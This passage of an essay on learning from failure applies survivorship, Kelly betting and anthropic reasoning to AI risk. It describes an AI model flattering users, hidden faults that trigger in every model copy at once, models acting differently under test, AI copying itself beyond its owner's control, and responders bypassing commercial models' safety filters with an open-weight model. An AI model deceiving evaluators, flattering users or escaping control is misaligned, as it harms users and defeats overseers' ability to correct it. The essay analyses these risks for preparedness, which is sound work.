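But the observer must be able to count the failed funds, and Lo notes that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have closed. The funds must also fail independently, which is hard to check. In one of Lo's examples, two funds' returns have a correlation below 1% overall but move almost identically in a rare catastrophe. If all 1,000 funds could only fail together, the observer would see no failures until all of them failed.

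Selection also works against the risky funds, even if no one keeps count, but slowly. If the two groups start with equal capital and reinvest everything, the risky group takes about 21 years to shrink to half the size of the safe group. Investors who chase high returns can reverse this. If new money adds 4% a year to the surviving risky funds, the group grows by about 8.7% a year (1.045 × 1.04) and gains market share, although it is still the worse investment.

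### Why investors can't screen it out

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show why it is hard for investors to write a contract that only a skilled manager would accept. Suppose that an unskilled manager has $100 million and wants to beat government bonds by 10% this year. He sells options that will pay out $110 million if an unlikely market event occurs, and collects $10 million for them. He now has $110 million, just enough to cover the payout. If the event doesn't occur, the fund has gained 10%, and if it does, the fund is wiped out. At that price, the chance of the event is at most about 9%.

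More generally, a manager with no skill can reproduce any series of excess returns for T years with a probability of at least

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T),

where x is 1 plus the excess return in each year. For 10% a year over ten years, this comes to 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. Foster and Young assume a common fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of its gains above a benchmark. On a $100 million fund, the unskilled manager then expects to earn over $40 million in ten years. A manager who really does beat the bonds by 10% every year earns over $80 million.

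The paper considers four standard remedies and finds that none distinguishes the skilled manager from the unskilled one. Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, but the unskilled manager's fund keeps rising until the day it fails. Others delay the bonus, but the false gains compound just fast enough to make up for the risk of failing before it is paid. Making the unskilled manager invest his own money doesn't change how much he earns relative to a skilled one, and he may be able to hedge that stake.

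A penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose a manager must put down a deposit D, which he loses if the fund fails. Let F be his total fee and X the product of the yearly factors above. A skilled manager could invest D on his own and turn it into DX, so he will accept the contract only if F > D(X − 1). An unskilled manager collects F with probability 1/X and otherwise loses D, so he will accept if F/X > D(1 − 1/X). Multiplying both sides by X gives the skilled manager's condition.

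The argument assumes a manager who cares only about expected earnings, but some managers would refuse to gamble with their reputations. Foster and Young reply that such a manager could spread his risk by starting several funds under separate names. The manager also doesn't have to be dishonest, because one who sincerely mistakes luck for skill is just as dangerous to his investors.

The final version of the article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, so investors also need to see a manager's positions and strategy. Lo shows that even this may not be enough. He describes a second version of his fund that trades 500 individual stocks, and its positions in any one of them look like ordinary bargain hunting. An investor would need to analyse how the positions change with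 prices to discover that the fund is selling crash insurance.

### What surviving firms learn

Alchian expected firms to copy whatever their successful rivals seemed to have in common. When those rivals succeeded by taking hidden tail risks, copying them spreads that risk. He was also sceptical of trial and error, which works only if people can tell success from failure. They often can't when conditions keep changing, and then "trial and error becomes survival or death." Studying other firms' failures could be a better guide.

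In *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others* (2007), Ji-Yub Kim and Anne Miner studied whether US commercial banks learn from other institutions' troubles. They related a bank's chance of failing to earlier failures and near-failures, in which an institution almost collapsed but recovered. They found evidence that both could help other banks survive. Near-failures are a promising source of lessons because the people involved are still in business and can explain what saved them.

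In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the record of orbital rocket launches to compare what organizations learned from successes and from failures. Organizations learned more from failures, and that knowledge faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on their previous experience and on the size of the failure.

In the US space shuttle program, it took a disaster to draw the attention that an earlier warning had not. In October 2002 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and struck a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. Three months later foam struck the wing of Columbia, which broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. Within months investigators had sifted through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.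 In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), a university press release, Desai advises analysing small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major ones.

These results warrant caution. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies a standard statistical method to simulated data in which no learning takes place, and the method still finds strong learning. Such an error can arise when a researcher compares each firm with its own average over the whole period, because a firm with above-average failures early on must then have below-average failures later. The critique cites *Failing to Learn?* among other studies, but that alone doesn't show that study's results are wrong.

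Studies of individuals also point the other way. In *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, a review of psychological research, Fishbach (2026) concludes that people learn less from failure than from success, even when the failure contains more information. SmartBrief's *Why we learn best when others fail* describes a study of 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 operations over ten years. The surgeons learned best from their own successes and from other surgeons' failures, possibly because people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances. An organization can partly avoid this bias by appointing investigators who had no part in the mistake.

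Rocket makers have another advantage over banks because a failed launch is obvious at once, whereas a bad loan can look profitable for years. *Failure is an option* (2024) describes how SpaceX made "fail fast, iterate quickly" its way of working. A company can do this with uncrewed rockets because each explosion costs money but kills no one, and it leaves engineers with data.

The evidence that banks learn from their own crises is weak. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz compared banks' stock returns in the 1998 crisis with their returns in the next one, measured from July 2007 to December 2008. CFA Institute's *This Time Is the Same* (2013) describes their sample, which contains only institutions that existed in July 1998 and were still around at the end of 2006. The banks hit hardest in 1998 did badly again, though they should have done relatively well if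 the experience had made them more careful. In both crises, banks that had grown quickly and relied on short-term borrowing tended to do worse, which suggests that the hardest-hit banks had kept the same business model.

Rebel Cole and Lawrence White's *Déjà Vu All Over Again* found something similar for failed banks. Standard measures of a bank's soundness, together with its investments in commercial real estate, explained the US failures of 2009 just as well as those of 1985 to 1992. Securities backed by home mortgages, which got much of the blame for the crisis, played no significant role. A bank with little capital is fragile in any decade, so part of this pattern would appear even if bankers had learned a lot. But banks choose how much to lend on commercial property, and heavy lending of this kind had already ruined many banks.

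Some people do learn part of the lesson. John Meriwether, who founded Long-Term Capital Management, opened another fund in 1999 with similar trades and less borrowing. The new fund suffered heavy losses in the next crisis and closed in 2009.

### Rules that tighten and then loosen

Governments can turn a lesson into rules for every bank at once, including those that haven't noticed it, but they may not keep those rules in force. The law professor John Coffee calls this pattern a "regulatory sine curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). In normal times, banks are well organized and care a great deal about the rules, while investors and taxpayers are scattered and each has little at stake. A crash makes the public angry enough for politicians to pass reforms. Then attention moves on, and the industry wins back some of what it lost as officials write the detailed rules, set the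 regulators' budgets and decide how strictly to enforce the law.

Another law professor, Roberta Romano, thinks laws passed in a panic are often bad and should expire unless legislators renew them. If she is right, some of the later loosening corrects mistakes, so the pattern alone can't show whether a country is forgetting a lesson or improving on it.

The United States has tightened bank rules after failures more than once, and large failures have followed. After the bank and savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that required regulators to act early when a bank's capital fell, and "never again" became a slogan. By 2009 bank failures had left the federal deposit insurance fund technically insolvent. Congress tightened the rules in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, but in 2018 it raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest requirements from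 $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion when it failed in 2023, fell between the two thresholds. People still dispute whether the older rules would have saved it, since much of its trouble came from ordinary mismanagement of interest-rate risk. Regulators proposed tougher capital rules a few months after its collapse.

The rules are now loosening again. Brunnermeier and Landau report that the United States has diluted those capital proposals and softened the supplementary leverage ratio, which limits a bank's borrowing relative to its assets, however risky those assets are. The European Union is debating a similar relaxation. The stated aim is to let banks compete with less regulated lenders, though governments could instead have regulated those lenders more strictly. Brunnermeier and Landau argue that the cycle recurs because safety rules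 come to look wasteful as memories of a crisis fade. Bankers see every day what the rules cost them in forgone loans and lower returns, but the benefit appears only in a crisis, and a good rule may prevent the crisis from happening.

### Does rescue weaken the lesson?

Rescues keep the people who could learn from a crisis in business, but spare some of them the losses that would have taught them. The economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura studied this in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), using banks' applications for capital from the US rescue program of 2008. The rescue encouraged banks that received help to take more tail risk by making riskier loans and buying riskier securities. They mostly did so within the categories that regulators use to measure risk, so their official capital ratios improved while their risk of default rose.

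Protection may have this effect even without a bailout. DeVaughn and Leary argue that temporary US rules meant to shield new banks from failure also keep them from developing good routines, which leaves them vulnerable. Whole markets can also come to depend on help. When strains appeared in US money markets in autumn 2025, the Federal Reserve stopped shrinking its bond holdings earlier than planned. Brunnermeier and Landau see this as a sign that the markets' need for public money now determines the size of the central bank's balance sheet.

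Governments can reduce moral hazard by saving a bank and punishing its owners, as the FDIC did with Silicon Valley Bank. But the large depositors it protected have less reason to check on their next bank. Refusing all help would teach a harsher lesson but do much more damage. About 9,000 US banks failed between 1930 and 1933, including some sound banks that were caught in a panic and didn't survive to learn from the reckless banks' mistakes.

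Finance is an imperfect standard for learning from failure. Bankers still repeat old mistakes, even though finance has had centuries of crises, thousands of separate bank failures to compare and usually a rescuer. Another industry could learn as well as finance does without learning ideally, but it could still be unsafe if its worst failures do more harm than a banking crisis.

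## What changes when a failure is final?

A country may lose years of growth to a banking crisis, but it carries on and can set the loss against the gains of other years. A final failure also takes away every year that would have followed. That finality makes a small risk much more serious when people take it repeatedly. It also makes the risk hard to measure, because nobody can observe the failure several times and count how often it happens.

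Suppose an activity has a 1% chance of disaster each year and people keep it up for a century. If they can recover from every disaster, they should expect about one disaster and 99 good years. If the first disaster is final, the same yearly risk leaves them with about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through the century and an average of only 63 good years.

If the risk of ruin in each period is a constant p, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero however small p is. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. A society can therefore run some risk of ruin and still have good prospects, as long as the risk keeps falling fast enough.

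### How much should a gambler stake?

Mathematicians have long studied final failure as the problem of gambler's ruin. Suppose a gambler with $25 can bet at even money on a coin that he calls correctly 60% of the time. If he bets $1 at a time and plays forever, his chance of going broke is (0.4/0.6)^25, or about 1 in 25,000. If he bets $5 at a time, it is (0.4/0.6)^5, or 13%. The odds on each bet are the same, but larger stakes leave him with less money to recover from a bad run.

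Now suppose he bets everything on every toss. Each toss multiplies his expected wealth by 1.2, because he has a 60% chance of doubling his money. After ten tosses his expected wealth is about $155, but he has any money left only if he has won all ten, and the chance of that is 0.6%.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a better strategy. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, grants that staking everything maximizes the gambler's expected capital, but calls this "little comfort" to someone who will almost surely end up with nothing. Kelly's gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of his wealth each time. If he wins with probability p, his wealth grows in the long run at the rate

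G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This rate is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is 20% for the 60% coin. A gambler who bets this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 tosses.

| Share staked | Growth of average wealth per toss | Growth of median wealth per toss | Average after 300 tosses | Median after 300 tosses |
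|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $9,500 | $2,300 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $3.2 million | $10,500 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $266 billion | $12 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | $14 trillion trillion | $0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake, but the median, which half of all players beat, peaks at a stake of 20%. A player who stakes 40% will typically lose money, even though the odds favour him on every toss.

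People don't find this obvious. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with a 60% chance of heads. Most players were students of economics or finance or young professionals at finance firms, and the instructions stated the odds in bold. The most anyone could win was $250, and in simulations, a player who staked between 10% and 20% of their money on each toss had a 95% chance of winning it. Only 21% of the players did, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players staked everything on a single toss, and only five had heard of Kelly's formula.

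### The average over many players and the path of one

Suppose 1,000 people each start with $25 and toss their own coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, betting everything on heads every time. After ten tosses, about six of them have $25,600 each and the other 994 have nothing. The average is about $155 per person. An investor who owned a share of every player's winnings would collect that average, but a single player will almost certainly end up with nothing.

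*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) states the difference formally. One can average the growth of wealth over more and more players, or over a longer and longer time for one player. If the result depends on whether the number of players or the length of time goes to infinity first, the process is non-ergodic, and the average over players is a poor guide to any one player's future. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) builds a theory of choice on this, and proposes that economists assume people optimize how their wealth changes over time instead of its expected value.

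Many economists object to this programme, whose best-known advocate is the physicist Ole Peters. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets it as advice to maximize the growth rate of an investment, and argues that Peters never defines the economic problem he wants to solve. Standard economics already accounts for ruin by measuring how much each level of wealth is worth to the person who holds it. Someone who values each doubling of wealth equally will choose Kelly's stake, while someone who values the billionth dollar as much as the first should bet everything every time and accept almost certain ruin. The dispute is about how people should choose, and doesn't affect the 99.4% chance of ruin.

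Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, replied to the coin experiment by pointing out that even a cautious player may sensibly risk everything in a game if he has money elsewhere. A player might have $25 in the game and $100 in the bank. Under Kelly's rule, he should stake 20% of his total wealth of $125 on a single toss, which is the full $25. The money in the bank is a reserve that lets him carry on after a loss. A company's investors often have such a reserve because they hold shares in many other companies, but humanity has none against its own extinction.

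### When all the funds share one flaw

The investor who owned a share of every player could count on the average return only because the players tossed separate coins. If the players all bet on the same toss, one loss would ruin them and the investor.

The same change affects the earlier example of 1,000 funds, each with a 5% yearly chance of ruin, where observers could spot the danger by counting failures. If all 1,000 instead share one flaw and can only fail together, each fund is as risky as before, and the expected number of failures in the first year is still 50. But there is now a 95% chance that none fail that year and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

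Observers then have a 77% chance (0.95^5) of seeing no failures for five years. If they do, every risky fund will have beaten the safe fund, and with no failed funds to warn them, more investors are likely to move their money into the risky group. If nobody finds the flaw, all 1,000 funds eventually lose everything on the same day.

An observer who suspects the flaw learns little by waiting. If she starts out thinking the funds are as likely to share this flaw as to have no flaw at all, she should still put the chance of the flaw at 44% after five clean years and 26% after twenty. If failures were independent, a single clean year would have settled the question.

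An observer learns no more from 1,000 funds with the same flaw than from one. If the funds instead used ten different designs, each with its own independent 5% risk, the chance of seeing no failure in five years would drop to about 8%. Variety therefore gives people information and protects them from losing everything at once.

Copies of one AI model may resemble the funds with a shared flaw. The copies do different work for different people, so a fault triggered by an unusual request will appear in one copy at a time, and developers can count the cases. But if the trigger is a condition that every copy meets at the same moment, no copy will show the fault before then, even if millions are running.

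### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that a system has run for 20 periods without ruin, and that the risk was the same in each. To see how large the risk could be, find the value of p at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 14% per period, though this upper limit is not an estimate of the likely risk. Someone who began by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now put the chance of ruin in the next period at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. That is lower, but still more risk than most people would accept when boarding a plane.

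As a rule of thumb, n periods without a failure rule out a risk above roughly 3/n per period. Showing that a risk is below 1% per period takes 299 such periods, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. Airlines can collect evidence on this scale because they make many flights a day and a crash does not stop the rest. People cannot gather evidence faster by running more trials when one failure would end everything, because each extra trial is another chance of that failure.

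The calculation also assumes that the periods are alike. If a company releases a more powerful model every few months, its early clean periods are evidence about the latest model only to the extent that the models share risks. But a record is rarely the only evidence. Engineers trust a new bridge before anyone has driven across it because they understand steel and loads. An equally good understanding of an AI system could justify confidence in it even if its record were short.

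### Can survivors trust their own history?

People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, since extinction would have left nobody to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have wiped them out.

They use the example of a huge volcanic eruption. Let P be the chance that one occurs in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that humanity is still here, the chance that there was an eruption in its past is

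PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a volcanic eruption has probability P = 0.5 and a planet's inhabitants survive one with probability Q = 0.1, then out of 200 planets, 100 would have an eruption and ten of those would keep their inhabitants. The other 100 would have no eruption and stay inhabited. Only ten of the 110 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past, although the true rate is one in two, which is 5.5 times higher. The gap widens as Q falls. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

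Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this conclusion ignores half the evidence. Long survival on a planet is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare there. The inhabitants should lower their estimate of the eruption rate for this reason, and raise it because survivors tend to have seen few eruptions. Thomas argues that these two adjustments cancel out, so the frequency the inhabitants observe is a fair guide to the true one.

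Some numbers show how the cancellation works. Take a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, and a million calmer ones, where it is 1/11. On both kinds, one eruption in ten leaves survivors. After eleven periods the planets look like this:

| | Dangerous planets | Calmer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Still inhabited | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one eruption in their past | 537 | 38,600 |
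| Share of inhabited planets with that history | 39% | 10% |

Someone whose planet has had exactly one eruption should think that eruptions are rare. That history is about four times as common among inhabited dangerous planets as among inhabited calmer ones, which by itself is evidence that her planet is dangerous. But calmer planets are about 280 times as likely to be inhabited at all, so among inhabited planets with her history, they outnumber dangerous ones by about 72 to 1.

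Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would have survived to see it if the Earth had been destroyed. She has the same geological evidence as people on Earth, and can plainly treat their long survival as a sign of low risk. Thomas sees no reason why people on Earth should conclude otherwise just because they could not have observed their own destruction. This is persuasive, though it relies on a view about how people should reason from their own existence that Thomas expects some philosophers to reject. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that selection problems arise for any set of things, whether or not they are observers, and that treating these problems as special to observers bypasses established methods of probability.

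The dispute matters less for AI than for volcanoes and asteroids. Ćirković and colleagues deal mainly with natural hazards, and say that we can usually learn little from deep history about dangers that people create. Even if Thomas is right that survivors can take their record at face value, they can learn less from a short record than from a long one. Life has survived eruptions and asteroids for billions of years, but people have been building powerful AI systems for only a few years.

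### Should a civilization follow Kelly's rule?

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander applied Kelly's reasoning to technology. He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared AI's opponents to the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s. Aaronson wrote that those activists were certain they were saving the world but left it more dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed about nuclear power, and he called science and technology great bets, which a civilization should take whenever it stakes much less than everything. Leaded gasoline and thalidomide turned out badly, and society mostly recovered from both.

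But Alexander argued that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. He imagined ten technologies that each have an even chance of going well. If they are like nuclear power, a few people die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If they are like AI, the chance that anyone survives all ten is 1 in 1,024. He didn't conclude that nobody should ever build AI, and said a world that never tried would be pretty depressing. He also allowed that every technology, even the first vaccine, carries a tiny risk of destroying the world.

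Kelly's formula does not allow that exception, because it treats total loss as infinitely bad. Under the formula, staking everything on the first vaccine would be wrong however small the risk. To accept small risks of extinction and reject large ones, a civilization has to decide how much it values survival compared with what it might gain, and the formula does not provide that valuation. Kelly also limited the formula to gamblers who can reinvest their winnings and choose the size of their stakes. He noted that if play stops after a set number of bets, the best strategy depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

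One of Alexander's readers replied that he had it backwards, because refusing a technology altogether is the bet that stakes everything. Refusal does have risks of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a new technology a civilization has a 0.2% chance each year of destroying itself, such as in a nuclear war. Its chance of lasting a century is about 82%. If the technology would halve that yearly risk but has a 5% chance of ending everything on first use, building it raises the chance of lasting the century to about 86%. Judged only by the chance of surviving the century, the technology would be worth building as long as the initial risk was below about 9.5%.

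Even so, refusing to build something is less final than building it. A civilization that refuses this decade can usually build it in the next, unless another disaster comes first. It loses the benefits in the meantime, and people who would have been cured may die, but it can still reverse its decision, which would be impossible after an extinction.

Another reader objected that AI development is gradual. A chess program was one bet and a chatbot was another, and people could see how each had gone before making a larger one. Betting this way is closer to what Kelly recommends than building everything at once or building nothing. It works if a system that goes wrong does limited damage and shows developers what to fix. But if the danger appears only above some level of ability, a developer may win a long series of small bets and then stake everything without knowing it.

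Several readers also pointed out that Alexander's alarming result came from the even odds he assumed. If each of the ten technologies had a 0.1% chance of ending everything, the chance of surviving them all would be 99%. The mathematics shows how quickly a repeated risk of ruin adds up. Whether AI can cause ruin at all depends on what AI systems could do and what people could still repair afterwards.

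## Which AI failures could be repaired?

Officials who take over a failing bank have to stop the run, decide who absorbs the losses, move the customers to a healthy institution and find out what went wrong. Those tasks suggest four questions about any AI failure: can anyone stop it, can anyone absorb the losses, can something sound replace what failed, and is anyone left who can learn from it? The answers in the table are rough, and less certain towards the bottom because nobody has experience of the worst failures.

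| Failure | Can anyone stop it? | Can anyone absorb the losses? | Can something replace what failed? | Is anyone left able to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty deployed model that its maker can withdraw | Yes | Usually | Usually, an older version or a rival's model | Yes |
| An agent that damages outside systems | Usually, once someone notices | Money and lost time, yes; leaked secrets, no | Mostly, from backups | Yes, if the logs survive |
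| Published model weights that prove dangerous | No, only particular uses | Depends on what people do with them | A safer version leaves the old copies in use | Yes, but nobody can correct every copy |
| AI that keeps running outside its owner's control | Uncertain | Depends on how far it has spread | Uncertain, since the tools for rebuilding may be compromised | Probably |
| An AI-assisted attack with mass deaths | Perhaps, after many deaths | Society can, at great cost; the victims can't | Institutions, yes; people, no | Yes |
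| Gradual loss of human skill or political control | In principle, but few may want to | For a long time, which hides the problem | Only by slow rebuilding | Yes, but they may lack the skill or power to act |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No | No | No | Nobody who could act on the lesson |

### Faults that the maker can withdraw

A company that runs a model on its own computers can take it offline or bring back an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company began restoring the old version within days and later explained how its tests had missed the problem.

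Replacing a faulty model can be harder than replacing a failed bank, because every copy of a model has the same faults. When Banco Popular failed, its customers moved to Santander, which had its own managers and loans. A hospital whose AI system misreads a certain kind of scan gains nothing by switching to another copy. It needs a different model, or radiologists who can still do the work. An earlier version may have the same fault, and so may a rival's model if both makers trained on the same bad data. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives corrupted data in shared training pipelines as an example of how a small AI error could spread. Banks can also share a weakness, such as holding similar mortgages, but they are never identical.

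Shared faults make one part of the repair easier, since a correction that works on one copy works on all of them. No regulator could fix a thousand banks with a single change. But the copies must still be able to receive the correction. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start up properly to download the fix, so technicians spent days repairing them by hand.

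### Damage outside the maker's systems

An AI agent with access to other people's systems can delete files, send money or expose private records. Its owner can usually cut off that access once someone notices, and the victims can restore lost files from backups, though how much they recover depends on how soon they find the damage. If an agent has been corrupting a customer database for six months and the company keeps only three months of backups, the company has no clean copy. Victims also can't make leaked records private again. Even so, they normally survive, and investigators can trace what the agent did if its logs are intact.

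Faults are harder to repair in open models, whose weights are published. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, change it and pass it on. Suppose a million people download a model and its maker later discovers a dangerous fault. If 99% of them switch to a corrected version, 10,000 people still have the old one, including anyone who wants to exploit the fault. Open models also make trouble harder to detect, because people can use and modify them with little oversight, according to Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organization RAND.

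Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but most published models do little harm, and the authorities can still act against particular uses, for instance by prosecuting fraud. Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies. But once the weights are out, nobody can deal with a newly discovered danger at its source, so the defence has to be elsewhere, such as in email filters or a bank's fraud checks.

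### AI that keeps running outside its owner's control

An AI system might copy itself to computers its owner doesn't control, so that the owner can no longer switch it off. The harm would depend on what the system does and how far it spreads. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls below the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. People could repair either of these, though not without losses. A strict loss of control is permanent and so, like permanent disempowerment, could not be repaired.

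Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive research on preventing a loss of control but very little on responding to one. Somani and colleagues reported in 2025 that governments had no common framework for such incidents. Developers tested and monitored their own models with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Companies' published safety frameworks did not set a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might also fail if an AI system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. The recommendations resemble ordinary emergency planning, with governments and companies agreeing on definitions, sharing information, rehearsing their procedures and preparing ways to contain a system quickly.

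RAND has also rehearsed the decisions that officials would face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first heard of a massive cyberattack by an unknown attacker. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer networks with no known motive. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that existing US capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far.

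The exercise is better evidence about preparation than about how hard containment would be, because the designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread. The players could have faced an easier problem if the agents had been discovered earlier. But confusion over who was attacking would delay the response in a real crisis too. In a bank run, by contrast, the authorities know which bank is in trouble and can usually call its managers.

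### Responders who depend on what failed

A central bank can create money and lend it without a failing bank's help, but people responding to an AI failure may need help from the developer whose system failed. The players in RAND's exercise observed that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might have to rely on AI developers to understand the attack. The players also wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, in case an attack compromised the ordinary ones.

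A milder form of this dependence appeared in July 2026, after an autonomous AI attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The models were working as their makers intended, but the team couldn't use them for the analysis. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that this choice attracted more attention than the attack.

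The open weights that nobody can recall were therefore useful as a reserve. A reserve model helps only if it doesn't share the fault that caused the emergency, and responders may not know whether it does until they need the model. People who can do the work without AI are a more independent reserve, if they have kept up their skills.

### Attacks that kill many people

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. It says AI could cause such harm by giving malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or by escaping its makers' control.

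Societies have survived far more deaths than that. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect ones. Governments and laboratories kept working, and the first vaccinations outside clinical trials began within a year of scientists identifying the virus. An AI-assisted attack on this scale would leave plenty of people able to investigate it and build better defences.

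The victims would gain nothing from those improvements. A court can move a bank's losses from bondholders to shareholders, but nobody can transfer a death, and compensating the family doesn't undo it. After an attack, unlike after a natural disaster, the attacker may strike again and others may copy the method. If the attacker got help from published weights, the survivors can't withdraw that help, so they have to improve their defences before the next attempt. A large enough attack could kill or incapacitate so many people that institutions stopped working, and the survivors might then be unable to recover.

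### Losses that build up slowly

People can also lose skills or political control without any single failure that they could respond to. Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence seizes the resources it needs. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

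This could happen even if every disruption looks manageable. In an invented example, a society starts with a resilience of 100, loses 10 in each disruption and regains 7 before the next. After 20 disruptions and partial recoveries, its resilience has fallen to 40. A shock of 50, which it could have survived at the start, would destroy it.

Kasirzadeh's own example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any news source start rioting. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

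One objection is that humanity survived and recovered when earlier civilizations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections carried vaccines and emergency loans, and most economies recovered. The scenario gives good reasons to expect a slow recovery, since every possible helper is in trouble at once, but weaker reasons to think that survivors could never rebuild.

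*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of control that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so these people have some influence even where they can't vote. If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs.

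The obvious repairs may make the problem worse. If machines replace workers, the state could tax the owners and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so the repair would work only while the state remained well disposed towards them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They also suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and strengthening democratic processes. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignore the limits gain an advantage. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

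Withdrawing a faulty model would not help here, because every AI system might be doing exactly what its users asked. People could also be getting richer while their influence shrank, which would make it harder to persuade them that anything had gone wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still needed for important work, they would keep some bargaining power and have more time to notice what they were losing.

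### Why a population may not go back

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why people who regret relying on AI might not stop, even though they could. Each person in a large population works either alone or with AI. People working alone earn an amount equal to their skill, from 0 for a novice to 1 for an expert, while everyone working with AI earns the same amount b. Skill grows with independent practice and fades with reliance on AI. From time to time, people compare themselves with someone else, and they are more likely to switch to that person's way of working if it earns more.

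A population of experts starts to adopt AI when b rises above 1, because only then does AI-assisted work beat expert work. If skills never faded, everyone would go back to working alone as soon as b fell below 1. But someone who gives up AI after long reliance has almost no skill, earns little at first and is likely to return to AI before relearning much. Others see no reason to follow. The population goes back only if b falls below a second, lower threshold. When people pay little attention to differences in earnings, this threshold is

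r / (1 + r),

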